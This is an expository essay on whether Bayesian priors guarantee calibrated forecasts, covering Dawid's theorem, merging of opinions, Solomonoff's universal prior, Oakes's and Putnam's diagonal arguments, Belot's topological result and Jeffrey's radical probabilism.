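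An agent's forecasts can become accurate even if its prior gives the true process no weight. Leike (2016) gives essentially this example in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. An agent is certain that a fair coin decides the weather. In fact, the chance of rain is 2/3 each day until the first dry day, and 1/2 from then on. An initial run of $t$ wet days is $(4/3)^t$ times as probable under the true process as under the agent's prior. This factor has no upper limit, so the prior cannot give the true process any positive weight $w$. But a dry day almost surely comes, and after it the agent's forecasts are exactly right.

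Giving positive probability to every finite record is not enough. An agent certain that each day has an independent 1/3 chance of rain meets this condition. If the true chance is 2/3, the agent still forecasts 1/3 every day, and its gap tends to −1/3. It gives prior probability zero to the event that more than half of all days are wet in the long run, even though that event has true probability one. Lindley's version of Cromwell's rule therefore doesn't guarantee calibration under the true process.

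### A coin of unknown bias

Dawid illustrated the view with the counting agent, whose prior is uniform over a coin's bias and whose forecast after $r$ wet days out of $n$ is $(r+1)/(n+2)$. The table shows its forecasts when the bias is 0.7 and exactly 70% of the recorded days were wet. The last column gives the root-mean-square difference between forecast and bias over all records of that length the coin could produce.

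| Days seen | Wet days | Forecast | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 = 0.500 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 7 | 8/12 ≈ 0.667 | 0.125 |
| 100 | 70 | 71/102 ≈ 0.696 | 0.045 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 701/1,002 ≈ 0.700 | 0.014 |

The argument above does not apply directly here, because a uniform prior gives each exact bias probability zero. The event that the long-run frequency of rain is exactly 0.7 therefore has prior probability zero, though it has probability one under a coin with that bias. The same holds for every other bias, so absolute continuity fails for every coin.

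Part of the argument is correct. The prior probability of failure is the average, over all biases, of the probability of failure under each. This average is zero, so the probability of failure is zero for every bias except perhaps those in a set of total length zero. But we can't conclude from this that any particular coin's bias lies outside that set, and a fair coin's might be in it.

Dawid's reasoning takes another route. Let $p_k$ be the true probability of rain on day $k$ given the record so far, and split the gap into two averages:

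$$g_n=\frac{1}{N_n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}s_k(f_k-p_k)\;+\;\frac{1}{N_n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}s_k(p_k-a_k).$$

The average on the right compares the true probabilities with the weather. Dawid's theorem holds for any countably additive distribution, so we can apply it to $\mu$ as if $\mu$ were a prior. The theorem then implies that this average almost surely tends to zero under $\mu$. The other average tends to zero whenever the forecasts approach the true probabilities. The counting agent's forecast never differs from the observed frequency by more than $1/(n+2)$, and by the law of large numbers the observed frequency almost surely approaches the bias. The agent is therefore almost surely calibrated under every coin, including fair ones.

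Dawid states the result for statistical models in general. Under weak technical conditions, the forecasts will in fact be calibrated if the data suffice to estimate the unknown quantities, the prior covers the whole model, and the model includes the true distribution. He adds that if calibration appears to fail, this discredits the whole model.

Success is much weaker evidence for the model. The counting agent's forecasts follow the observed frequency, so it passes the everyday test whenever that frequency settles down, and Dawid thought that only pathological processes would keep it from settling. Suppose rain follows a wet day 80% of the time and a dry day 20% of the time. Half of all days are wet in the long run, so the forecasts approach 50% and the agent passes the everyday test. But a critic who checks only the days after rain finds forecasts near 50% and rain 80% of the time, a gap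 of −0.3.

### Merging

The coin argument needed the forecasts to approach the true probabilities. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that absolute continuity guarantees this, and a great deal more. If $P$ and $\mu$ are countably additive and $\mu$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$, then with $\mu$-probability one

$$\sup_A\big|P(A\mid a_1,\dots,a_n)-\mu(A\mid a_1,\dots,a_n)\big|\;\to\;0 .$$

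The supremum runs over all events, including those that concern the entire infinite future. The agent's opinions are said to merge with the truth.

The theorem is usually explained using two people who start with different priors and watch the same data. Their opinions converge if they agree on which events are possible, as Miller and Sanchirico (1996) put it in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*. According to QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, if one person's prior is absolutely continuous with respect to the other's, that person must be certain that the two will come to agree. The other person need not be certain of this unless the condition also holds in the reverse direction.

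The theorem holds because, under absolute continuity, the ratio of the true probability of the record to the agent's probability of it almost surely settles at a finite positive value. Any lasting disagreement about the days ahead would move the ratio again, so the agent and the true process must eventually nearly agree about them. In Leike's example, each wet day multiplies the ratio by 4/3 until the first dry day, which multiplies it by 2/3, and after that it stays constant. For the agent who gives a wet day probability 1/3 when the true probability is 2/3, each wet day doubles the ratio and each dry day halves it. The ratio grows without limit because wet days are twice as common.

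Dawid doubts that data come from a true process at all, so he could object to the set-up. A conversation with him motivated *Convergence of opinions* (2023), which proves a version of the theorem in terms of betting, without assuming true probabilities. Either two forecasters' predictions converge, or someone can discredit at least one of the forecasters by betting successfully against them. But this version doesn't determine which forecaster will be discredited, and two forecasters who agree may be equally bad.

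Agreement about the whole future is more than calibration requires. Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, recalls the classic example from Laplace, who reckoned that the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days. The counting agent's rule then gives a probability of 1/1,826,215 that it will not rise tomorrow, which seems reasonable enough. But after $n$ sunrises in a row, the same agent gives probability

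$$\frac{n+1}{n+k+1}$$

to $k$ more. The chance that the sun rises on each of the next 1,826,214 days is therefore exactly 1/2, and the chance that it rises forever is zero, no matter how long the record grows. If the sun does in fact always rise, the agent's forecast for tomorrow converges to the truth, but its opinion about forever never improves.

Kalai and Lehrer (1992), in *Weak and strong merging of opinions*, studied a weaker notion that fits this case, weak merging, which requires agreement only about the next $d$ days, for each fixed $d$. The counting agent merges weakly with every coin, but no prior can merge with every coin in Blackwell and Dubins's sense. A prior that did would have to give positive probability to the event that the long-run frequency is exactly 0.7. Otherwise that probability would stay at zero, while the true probability under a coin with bias 0.7 is one. The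 same holds for every other number between 0 and 1. These events are mutually exclusive, and no prior can give positive probability to uncountably many mutually exclusive events.

Lehrer and Smorodinsky's *Compatible Measures and Merging* weakened the requirement again, enough that calibration can begin to fail. Almost weak merging allows forecasts to keep being wrong, as long as the share of days on which they are wrong shrinks to zero. Suppose it rains every day, and an agent forecasts rain with certainty except on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, when it says 50%. Its average error over all days tends to zero, but its gap on the exceptional days stays at −0.5.

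*Calibrated Forecasting and Merging* (Kalai, Lehrer and Smorodinsky, 1999) proves a full equivalence between notions of merging and notions of calibration. For next-day forecasts, the split of the gap has already shown that the agent passes if its forecasts approach the true probabilities. To prove the converse, suppose the forecasts do not approach the true probabilities. Then for some margin, say 0.1, there is a positive true probability that the forecast is too high by more than that margin on infinitely many days, or too low by more than that margin on infinitely many days. Suppose it is too high, and select exactly those days. This selection rule is legitimate because the record determines both the forecast and the true probability. On the selected days the weather matches the true probabilities on average, so the gap stays above 0.1.

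An agent that almost surely passes every test must therefore have forecasts that converge to the truth. This is striking because it connects probabilities that nobody can observe to a simple count of wet days. But the critic in the argument used a rule that only someone who knew the true process could write down, so passing the tests that people happen to think of gives a weaker assurance.

### A prior over every computable process

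If a prior has to contain the truth, one naturally wants it to contain as much as possible. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every process a computer program could simulate. The set of such processes is infinite but countable, so each can have positive weight.

Suppose a universal computer, one that can run any program, receives input bits chosen by fair coin tosses. Let $M(x)$ be the probability that its output begins with the record $x$. A given program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so short programs get the most weight.

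Now let $\mu$ be any computable process. Some program, say of $K$ bits, reads further coin tosses and uses them to print outcomes with the probabilities that $\mu$ prescribes. With probability $2^{-K}$ the first tosses spell out this program, and the later tosses then supply its randomness. Hence

$$M(x)\;\ge\;2^{-K}\mu(x)\quad\text{for every record } x .$$

This property is called dominance. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, define a universal prior as any member of a certain large class that dominates all the other members. There are many such priors, including one for each choice of universal computer.

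$M$ is not quite a prior as we have defined one. Some programs halt or run forever without printing anything more, so $M(x0)+M(x1)$ is less than $M(x)$, and the probabilities of a wet and a dry day sum to less than one. Solomonoff repaired this by dividing:

$$M_{\text{norm}}(1\mid x)=\frac{M(x1)}{M(x0)+M(x1)} .$$

Normalization can only raise the probability of a record, because it replaces the divisor $M(x)$ with a smaller number. The normalized prior therefore keeps the dominance property. It also obeys the probability axioms, so Dawid's theorem applies to it. By the absolute continuity argument, this one fixed prior is calibrated almost surely under every computable process.

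The universal prior is the best case for the view. Hutter notes that the class of computable distributions includes all of today's valid physical theories. But no program can calculate the universal prior's forecasts, with or without the repair. Hutter regards it as a gold standard for practitioners to approximate, and the guarantee doesn't automatically hold for an approximation.

### What a grain of truth costs

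Dominance also limits how much an agent can lose by not knowing the truth in advance. Charge a forecaster each day the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A forecast of 50% costs $\ln 2\approx0.69$ whatever the weather, and a confident forecast costs little if it is right and a great deal if it is wrong. Summed over a record $x$, these charges come to $-\ln P(x)$. If the prior gives weight $w$ to a hypothesis $\nu$, then $P(x)\ge w\,\nu(x)$, and taking logarithms gives

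$$-\ln P(x)\;\le\;-\ln \nu(x)+\ln\frac1w .$$

The agent's total loss never exceeds that of the hypothesis $\nu$ by more than $\ln(1/w)$. This holds for every record, of any length, whether or not $\nu$ is true.

For the believer who gives the coin a weight of 0.001, the limit on total extra log loss is $\ln 1000\approx6.9$. The total reaches this limit exactly on the day the pattern first breaks, and doesn't grow afterwards. If the weather is deterministic and an agent gives weight 0.001 to the right sequence, the agent can favour the wrong outcome at most nine times. Each such mistake at least halves the probability the agent gives to the whole record, and ten halvings would take it below 0.001, which is impossible because the right sequence alone contributes that much.

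When the hypothesis is true, the bound also limits the errors in the forecasts. Hutter and Muchnik cite Solomonoff's result that the expected total, over all days, of the squared differences between forecast and true probability is at most $\tfrac12\ln(1/w)$. With $w=0.001$ this is about 3.45, so the expected number of days on which the forecast is off by 0.1 or more is at most 345, however long the agent runs. Hutter and Muchnik also proved that, for a related measure of distance between forecasts and true probabilities, the chance that the total exceeds $\ln(1/w)$ by $c$ or more is at most $e^{-c/2}$, which is below 1% for $c=10$.

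The counting agent gives no coin a positive weight, but its loss is only slightly higher. It gives each record with $r$ wet days out of $n$ the probability $1/\big[(n+1)\binom nr\big]$. There are $\binom nr$ such records, and they are equally likely under any coin, so no coin can give one of them a probability above $1/\binom nr$. The counting agent's total loss therefore exceeds any coin's by at most $\ln(n+1)$, which is 6.9 after a thousand days and 13.8 after a million. Hutter shows that the universal prior's loss exceeds that of any computable mixture, including this one, by at most a constant. Its loss is therefore within $\ln(n+1)$ plus a constant of any coin's, even if no program can compute the coin's bias and the coin is thus outside its class.

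### Sequences from outside the class

The loss bound holds on every sequence, but it does not guarantee calibration on every sequence, because it compares the agent only with its own hypotheses, and all of these may be bad. In strictly alternating weather, for example, the counting agent's loss stays within $\ln(n+1)$ of the best coin's, yet the agent still fails the odd-day test.

The universal prior handles alternating weather well because a short program produces it. It is harder to tell whether the universal prior is calibrated on sequences that no computable process would plausibly produce. The usual way to prove that it performs well in some respect is to find a program in the mixture that does so and apply the loss bound. Suppose it rains on only half of the days to which the universal prior gives a 70% chance of rain. A forecaster that copied its forecasts but said 50% on those days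 would reduce its loss by about 0.09 per day on average. If this forecaster were in the mixture, the total reduction would grow without limit and contradict the bound. But no program can calculate the universal prior's forecasts in order to copy them, so the proof fails and the question remains open.

Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, settled part of this question by a different method. Suppose the weather on each even-numbered day repeats the day before, while the odd-numbered days follow no computable process. The even days are easy to predict, but the whole sequence lies outside the class, so neither dominance nor merging implies that the universal prior will learn to predict them. They proved that the normalized version does. More generally, if a program sometimes predicts the next bit, sometimes abstains, is always right when it predicts,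 and makes infinitely many predictions on a sequence, then the normalized prior's probability for the predicted bit tends to one.

Their proof relies on the programs whose output breaks the pattern. The break marks a definite point in the output, so each of these programs also describes a record that ends exactly there. As the record grows, the total weight of these descriptions becomes negligible compared with that of all the programs that print the record and then continue.

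Without normalization the result is false. On some sequences with the same copying pattern, $M$'s probability for the copied bit does not tend to one, because $M$ continues to assign probability to the sequence ending. Lattimore and colleagues found this surprising because earlier results had not depended on normalization. Normalization therefore matters for calibration.

The theorem of Lattimore and colleagues covers only patterns that determine the selected bits completely. It doesn't cover a pattern in which it rains on 70% of the days a program selects, with no way to tell which of those days will be rainy. Calibration is mostly about cases like this, and Lattimore and colleagues left the extension to them open, remarking that it would probably need a different approach.

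Merging holds with probability one under the true process, which does not guarantee that it holds on any particular sequence. Hutter and Muchnik's main result, however, is that for some universal priors it can fail even on a sequence that is random in Per Martin-Löf's sense, meaning that the sequence passes every test of randomness a program could carry out. In their construction, the sequence passes every such test for a fair coin, yet the forecasts do not converge to 50%. The result concerns unnormalized priors, and they did not know whether it holds for all of them. Failure to converge does not imply miscalibration, since errors in both directions could cancel. Still, the usual guarantee may not cover a sequence that passes every computable test for a process in the class.

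### What the assumption costs

The guarantee depends on the assumption that the prior contains the truth, and no finite record can establish that assumption. The agent who says 1/3 when the truth is 2/3 gives positive probability to everything it will ever see, so no observation strictly rules out its prior. *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that one basic problem for an agent that is part of the world it models is that the real world isn't in its hypothesis space. The universal prior has this problem too, because a world that contains an agent with uncomputable forecasts may itself be uncomputable.

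Even when a prior contains the truth, it may give the truth too little weight to help. If the shortest program for the true process has a million bits, the universal prior gives it a weight of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. Solomonoff's bound then allows daily forecasts to be off by 0.1 or more on nearly 35 million days, or about 95,000 years. The agent may learn much faster than this, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

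For agents with ordinary priors, the more serious risk is giving the truth a weight of exactly zero. The counting agent is calibrated if the weather behaves like a series of coin tosses, and anyone who adopts its prior assumes that it does.

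## The view that no prior can guarantee calibration

A prior can guarantee calibration without any assumption about the weather only if it is calibrated on every possible sequence of weather. In 1982 Dawid called such a prior self-calibrating and thought that nothing else could remove the conflict he saw between coherence and calibration. He considered its existence "doubtful although not impossible", as Oakes quotes him. In 1985 Oakes proved that no such prior exists.

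### Oakes's proof

Take any prior, and let $x$ be the agent's forecast for tomorrow. Oakes makes the true chance of rain $f(x)$, where $f$ is a function from $[0,1]$ to $[0,1]$ that never returns the number put into it. One function that works is

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}x+\tfrac12 & \text{if } 0\le x\le\tfrac12,\\[2pt] x-\tfrac12 & \text{if } \tfrac12<x\le1.\end{cases}$$

The true chance of rain is 80% when the agent forecasts 30%, and 20% when it forecasts 70%. This defines an ordinary probability distribution over sequences, because the agent's forecast, and therefore $f(x)$, depends only on past weather.

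On each day the agent says exactly 30%, the chance of rain is 80% regardless of what came before, so the weather on these days behaves like repeated tosses of one biased coin. If there are infinitely many such days, it almost surely rains on 80% of them under the true process. An event with probability one can't be empty, so there is at least one sequence on which the agent is miscalibrated.

If an agent never repeats a forecast, each exact number is forecast on at most one day, so the argument must pool days with different forecasts. With the function above, the true chance is exactly 1/2 higher than the forecast on every day with a forecast up to 1/2. If there are infinitely many such days, the gap over them tends to −0.5. If there are infinitely many days with higher forecasts, the gap over those tends to +0.5. At least one of the two groups is infinite, so the agent fails whether or not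 its forecasts repeat.

The function is discontinuous at 1/2, and any function Oakes could use must be discontinuous somewhere, because the proof needs $f(x) \neq x$ for every $x$. The graph of a continuous function from $[0,1]$ to $[0,1]$ starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it meets the diagonal at some point, where $f(x)=x$. The proof therefore depends on a sharp distinction between nearly equal forecasts, which is why an agent can escape its conclusion if the critic uses smooth tests or the agent randomizes its forecasts.

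### Weather that contradicts every forecast

Dawid's comment *The Impossibility of Inductive Inference*, printed with Oakes's article, gave a version of Oakes's example in which the true process is deterministic. In *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, V'yugin (2008) states the rule that it rains if the forecast is below 1/2 and stays dry otherwise.

We can run this rule against the counting agent, whose forecast after $r$ wet days out of $n$ is $(r+1)/(n+2)$.

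| Day | Wet days so far | Forecast | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 0 | 1/2 | dry |
| 2 | 0 of 1 | 1/3 | wet |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 1/2 | dry |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | 2/5 | wet |
| 5 | 2 of 4 | 1/2 | dry |
| 6 | 2 of 5 | 3/7 | wet |

This pattern continues forever, with the agent forecasting exactly 50% on odd days, which are dry, and slightly less than 50% on even days, when it rains. The gap is +0.5 on odd days and tends to −0.5 on even days.

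The same rule spoils any other agent. On days with a forecast of at least 1/2 it never rains, so the average forecast on those days is too high by at least 1/2. On days with a lower forecast it always rains, so the average is too low by more than 1/2. Because at least one group contains infinitely many days, we have the following theorem:

*For every forecasting system, and therefore for every prior, there is a sequence on which the system is not high-low calibrated.*

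Belot describes high-low calibration as so weak that almost any interesting notion of calibration implies it, so failing it is serious. But the test has a sharp cutoff at 50%, and the counting agent's failure depends on that cutoff. From day 9 on, all its forecasts lie between 45% and 55%, and it rains on half of those days. A critic who pools every day in that range finds that the gap between the average forecast and the frequency of rain tends to zero. By day 1,000 the agent's forecast is 500/1,001, or about 49.95%, and the critic can expose the failure only by distinguishing that forecast from 50%.

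Shifting the weather by one day also changes the result. If the alternation begins with a wet day, the forecasts are 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2 and so on. None is below 1/2, so all the days fall into one group, and both the average forecast and the frequency of rain in that group tend to 50%. The agent passes the high-low test but still fails a test restricted to forecasts of exactly 50%, because every day with that forecast is wet.

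The proof does not require an adversary, though it is often told as a game in which Nature sees the forecast each morning and then picks the weather to make the forecaster miscalibrated. The agent's forecasts depend only on past weather, so anyone who knows its prior can write out in advance the whole sequence that would make it miscalibrated. The weather may follow that sequence for reasons unrelated to the agent, as alternating weather might.

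### Why the agent remains certain

Dawid's 1982 theorem implies that every prior gives probability zero to failing the high-low test. The spoiling sequence doesn't contradict this, because the agent considers it as unlikely as a sequence of that kind could be. Each day's weather is an outcome to which the agent gave a probability of at most 1/2. Multiplying these probabilities shows that the prior $P$ satisfies

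$$P(\text{first } n \text{ days of the spoiling sequence})\;\le\;2^{-n}.$$

The probability of the whole sequence is at most $2^{-n}$ for every $n$, so it is zero. The counting agent gives the six days in the table probability 1/140, below the bound of 1/64. It gives the first ten days probability 1/2,772, below the bound of 1/1,024.

The bound assumes that the agent always has a forecast. An agent that is sure odd days are wet has no forecasts left once the rule makes day 1 dry, because it gave that outcome probability zero. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, says such a predictor would "go into a coma", a phrase borrowed from the philosopher Kevin Kelly. If we fill in the missing forecasts, the rule goes on contradicting them, whatever they are.

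The theorem implies that each prior fails on some sequence, but not that all priors fail on the same one. For any sequence, the prior that is certain of it predicts it perfectly. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, makes the point with an agent certain that a fair coin decides each bit. Its forecast is always 1/2, so its spoiling sequence consists entirely of zeros, which an agent certain of zeros predicts without error. A prior must give probability zero to its own spoiling sequence, but it can give positive probability to another prior's.

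We could try to repair this with a new prior that gives 99% of the weight to the counting agent and 1% to the sequence that spoiled it, alternation beginning with a dry day. The new agent would learn that sequence. But its forecast for day 1 is now 0.99 × 1/2 = 0.495, which is below 1/2, so the rule makes day 1 wet. That rules out the added sequence, and the agent then forecasts as the counting agent would after one wet day. The new spoiling sequence runs wet, dry, dry, wet, dry, wet, and alternates from then on.

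We could add that sequence too, and then the next one. Even if we add infinitely many, with weights that sum to at most one, the result is a single prior, and the theorem applies to it. A prior can contain many possible truths, in the previous view's sense, but never the process that contradicts the prior's forecasts.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had used the same construction in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to develop a logic of induction that would define how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis, much as deductive logic defines whether one statement follows from another. According to Neth, in 1985 Dawid connected Oakes's result to Putnam's.

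Putnam set two requirements for an adequate inductive method, as Sterkenburg explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2016). First, if the data follow a pattern that a program could produce, then after enough data the method must give the correct next outcome a probability above 1/2 and keep it there. Second, a program must be able to carry out the method. Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter shows in a few lines that no method satisfies both.

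Suppose a program calculates an agent's forecasts exactly. A slightly longer program can calculate each forecast and then print an outcome to which the agent gave probability at most 1/2. The resulting sequence is therefore computable, yet the agent never gives the correct next outcome a probability above 1/2. This is called a diagonal argument because it resembles Cantor's proof that no list contains every infinite sequence of bits, which constructs a sequence that differs from the nth sequence on the list in the nth place.

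Oakes's conclusion is about calibration and Putnam's is about learning, but only Putnam points out that if the agent's forecasts are computable, so is the weather that makes them fail. The agent then fails in a world that follows a definite law, which another forecaster could know and use.

The spoiling sequence also defeats a more modest hope for induction. Hans Reichenbach conceded that no method could be shown to work in every world, but he hoped to show that induction works whenever any method does. The program that prints this sequence predicts every day without error, so its total log loss is zero. The agent's log loss is at least $\ln 2\approx0.69$ a day, or about 253 after a year, which is no better than always forecasting 50%. So no computable method can come close to the best computable method on every sequence.

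One of Putnam's examples was the law that the prime-numbered places are occupied by red. He held that existing inductive methods could establish such a law, so an adequate reconstruction of them must be able to as well. Sterkenburg reports that Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. Carnap considered only laws of finite span, in which the chance of an outcome depends on a fixed number of the outcomes just before it, and the prime-number law is not of this kind.

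Carnap's restriction does not protect the counting agent, because alternation is a law of span one. The agent counts wet days and ignores their order, so Putnam would call its method "not 'clever' enough to learn that position in the sequence is relevant". A richer prior could give positive weight to every pattern that eventually repeats. Its spoiling sequence would then never settle into repetition, and Carnap could dismiss it as a law that nobody would take seriously. Carnap's reply therefore works for some priors, but only with an added assumption about which laws are possible, and a guarantee on every sequence was meant to hold without such assumptions.

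Putnam thought that scientists escape the argument because they keep proposing new theories. His preferred method considers the hypotheses that people have put forward and accepts the earliest one that fits all the data. The method is sure to settle on the true computable hypothesis only if somebody proposes it. If a program supplied the proposals and the method always made a prediction, the combination would be a computable forecasting system with its own spoiling sequence. So every fixed rule that turns past data into a definite forecast has this weakness, whether or not it is Bayesian.

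### The universal prior and its approximations

Solomonoff's universal prior meets Putnam's first demand because it learns every computable sequence, but it fails the second because no program can calculate its forecasts. No program can generate its spoiling sequence either.

The normalized universal prior obeys the probability axioms, so Dawid's rule still yields such a sequence for it, in which it rains on exactly the days when the prior's forecast is below 1/2. The universal prior is therefore miscalibrated on some sequences outside its class if the critic sorts days by the prior's own forecasts with a sharp threshold at 1/2. This leaves open what happens when the critic uses only selection rules that a program could apply to past weather.

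Any agent people could build would have to approximate the universal prior, and an approximation does much worse. A computable approximation gives probability zero to at least one computable sequence and is miscalibrated on it. Neth adds that a common defense of the universal prior may not carry over to computable approximations. The defense is that the choice of universal computer doesn't matter in the long run, because any two universal priors merge with probability one under either of them. But two computable approximations may disagree about which sequences have probability zero, and then the merging theorem does not apply.

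Their disagreement can even grow. Neth cites a 2018 theorem of Nielsen and Stewart that if one prior is not absolutely continuous with respect to another, it gives positive probability to the distance between them tending to one, the maximum, as both are updated on the same data. This is the distance used in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem. Defenders could allow only approximations that agree on which events have probability zero, but these would all rule out some of the same computable sequences from the start, and the universal prior was supposed to rule out none.

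### How many sequences are bad

Mark Schervish, who also commented on Oakes's article in 1985, showed that each prior fails on many more sequences than its own spoiling sequence and a few others like it. According to Belot, Schervish's comment establishes that every forecasting system fails to be high-low calibrated on uncountably many sequences, and that there are uncountably many sequences on which every computable forecasting system fails.

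To see how this can happen, we need to know how long an adversary must spoil an agent's forecasts to undo a good record. Suppose the agent has been forecasting for $T$ days, and the adversary then applies Dawid's rule for another $7T$ days. Of the $8T$ days in total, at least $4T$ fall into one of the two groups, forecasts of at least 1/2 or forecasts below it. At most $T$ of the days in that group are old, so at least three quarters are spoiled. Each spoiled day has an error of at least 1/2 in one direction, and each old day has an error of at most 1/2 in the other. The size of the gap in that group is therefore at least

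$$\frac34\cdot\frac12-\frac14\cdot\frac12=\frac14 .$$

So the adversary can leave some days alone. The adversary lets the weather on day 1 be anything, then spoils the next seven days, lets day 9 be anything, then spoils for seven times as long as the record so far, and so on. After each round of spoiling, one of the groups has a gap of at least 0.25, so one group has such a gap infinitely often, and the agent is not calibrated. There are infinitely many free days, and each can be wet or dry independently of the others, so uncountably many different sequences can be made this way.

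There are only countably many computable forecasting systems, so we can list them. To defeat them all, the adversary spoils one system at a time, in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, and so on. Each turn lasts seven times as long as the record so far. Every system comes up infinitely often, and after each of its turns it has a gap of at least 0.25 in one of its groups. Free days between the turns again make the number of such sequences uncountable.

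No program could produce any of these sequences, because it could also be used to forecast the sequence perfectly. Whether they matter depends partly on whether the world could produce them. Schervish saw no reason to rule this out, remarking that Nature is not, to his knowledge, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians".

As Foster and Vohra note, he also saw that discrediting many forecasters is harder than discrediting one. If one forecaster says 30% and another says 70%, rain counts against the first but in favour of the second. The adversary above gets around this by targeting one system at a time, but the turns become extremely long. If the first turn lasts one day, the tenth system on the list has its first turn after about $7\times10^{47}$ days, and until then its record may look excellent. The result shows that no computable system is calibrated in the limit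 on such a sequence, but it doesn't show how well calibrated any of them is over a human lifetime.

Schervish concluded that failing to be calibrated is as normal as succeeding. Dawid replied that the sequences Schervish described, on which every computable forecasting system is miscalibrated, are still rare in one sense, because every computable prior gives the set of them probability zero. A Bayesian agent with a computable prior is miscalibrated on all of these sequences, and it gives probability zero to the set of sequences on which it is miscalibrated.

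An uncountable set can be small. The Cantor set is what remains of the interval from 0 to 1 after removing its open middle third, then the open middle thirds of the two remaining pieces, and so on forever. It has uncountably many points but a total length of zero. Showing that there are uncountably many bad sequences is therefore not enough to show that they are common.

### Belot's theorem

Belot answered Dawid with a different notion of size, taken from topology. A set of sequences is nowhere dense if every finite record has a finite extension that no sequence in the set begins with. The sequences in which it never rains two days running form such a set, because adding two wet days to any record rules them all out. A meagre set is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets. The sequences in which it rains two days running only finitely often form a meagre set. For each day, the sequences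 in which this never happens after that day form a nowhere dense set, and the union of these sets contains every sequence in which it happens only finitely often. Topologists call a property typical if the sequences that lack it form a meagre set.

Belot proves that no forecasting system is high-low calibrated on typical sequences. The proof uses the Banach–Mazur game, in which two players build an infinite sequence by taking turns adding finite strings of any length. Here Player 1 wins if the agent is high-low calibrated on the finished sequence, and Player 2 wins otherwise. John Oxtoby proved in 1957 that the set of sequences on which Player 1 wins is meagre exactly when Player 2 has a strategy that always wins.

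Suppose they play against the counting agent.

1. Player 1 opens with a wet day and a dry day. The forecasts were 1/2 and 2/3, so the gap among forecasts of at least 1/2 is only about 0.08.
2. Player 2 applies Dawid's rule. The next forecast is 1/2, so she writes a dry day, which raises that gap to about 0.22. The following forecast is 2/5, so she writes a wet day. This is the only day so far with a forecast below 1/2, and its gap is −0.6. She has passed 0.25 and ends her turn.
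3. Player 1 now tries to repair the damage. Suppose he adds a thousand days that suit the agent and bring both gaps close to zero.
4. Player 2 applies Dawid's rule again until one of the gaps reaches 0.25 in size. The record has 1,004 days, so she needs at most 7,028 more.

However many good days Player 1 writes on a turn, Player 2 can then write seven times as many bad ones. He may bring both gaps near zero infinitely often, but she also moves infinitely often, and each time she leaves a gap of at least 0.25 in one of the groups. At least one of the gaps therefore cannot tend to zero, so Player 2 wins every game. By Oxtoby's theorem, the set of sequences on which the agent is calibrated is meagre.

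The result extends to all computable forecasting systems, because there are countably many of them and each is calibrated only on a meagre set. The union of countably many meagre sets is meagre, so on a typical sequence every computable forecasting system fails to be calibrated. This is stronger than Schervish's result, since the Cantor set is meagre and the set of sequences on which all these systems fail is not. Belot thinks it casts doubt on the idea that rationality requires agents to be certain of their own calibration.

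But a set of sequences can be typical in this sense and still have probability zero. Player 2 could instead use her turns to write dry days until fewer than 10% of all days have been wet, then wet days until more than 90% have been. The long-run frequency of rain would then never settle, so the sequences on which it does settle form a meagre, or topologically negligible, set. Under a fair coin, the frequency almost surely settles at 50% and the counting agent is almost surely calibrated, even though the sequences on which it succeeds are also meagre.

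Dawid thought that only pathological processes keep the frequency of rain from settling, and he could therefore say that Belot's typical sequences are all pathological. That would weaken the claim that failure is the normal case, but it wouldn't restore the guarantee, because the counting agent still fails on strict alternation, where the frequency settles at 50%.

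## The view that calibration must be required separately

Suppose an agent's 80% forecasts have come true 90% of the time over several hundred events. Most people would advise it to start saying 90%, but conditionalization may never lead it to do so. If its prior treats the events as independent, each with an 80% chance, it will forecast 80% for the next event whatever its record, without violating any axiom of probability.

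On the fourth view, an agent that fails to adjust in this situation is irrational even though it is coherent. It should notice that its 80% forecasts are too low and raise them, whether or not it has a hypothesis that explains the gap. It can't do this with Bayes' rule alone, because the rule only works out what the prior implies about the data. Many people who recommend Bayes' rule also chart how often their 80% forecasts come true. On this view they are right to do so, but they are holding themselves to a standard that isn't part of Bayes' rule.

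### Radical probabilism

The view needs an account of how an agent may change its probabilities for reasons other than a new observation. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey supplied one, which he called radical probabilism. A classical Bayesian agent learns only from observations it is certain of, but Skyrms (1995), in *Convergence in Radical Probabilism*, quotes Jeffrey's claim that an observation rarely or never raises a proposition's probability to 1.

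Jeffrey's best-known rule covers cases like that of the agent that sees a puddle and becomes 80% sure it rained in the night. If an agent's probability for $A$ changes to $c$, and its probabilities conditional on $A$ and on not-$A$ stay the same, then its new probability for any other proposition $B$ is

$$c\,P(B\mid A)+(1-c)\,P(B\mid \text{not-}A).$$

Suppose the agent thinks a football pitch has a 90% chance of being muddy after rain and a 20% chance otherwise. Its new probability of mud is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. With $c=1$ the formula reduces to ordinary conditionalization. Jeffrey considered the rule permissible but not compulsory, and he saw no need for uncertain evidence to rest on certain evidence. Huttegger (2017), in *Radical Probabilism*, quotes his remark that it can be "probabilities all the way down, to the roots".

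This leaves an agent free, within limits, to change its mind after thinking longer. Skyrms (2006), in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, derives one limit for an agent that has probabilities about its own later probabilities. If bets placed at different times can't guarantee the agent a loss, its probabilities must form a martingale, which means its probability for a proposition today must equal the probability it expects, on average, to give it tomorrow. The derivation assumes no particular rule for changing beliefs.

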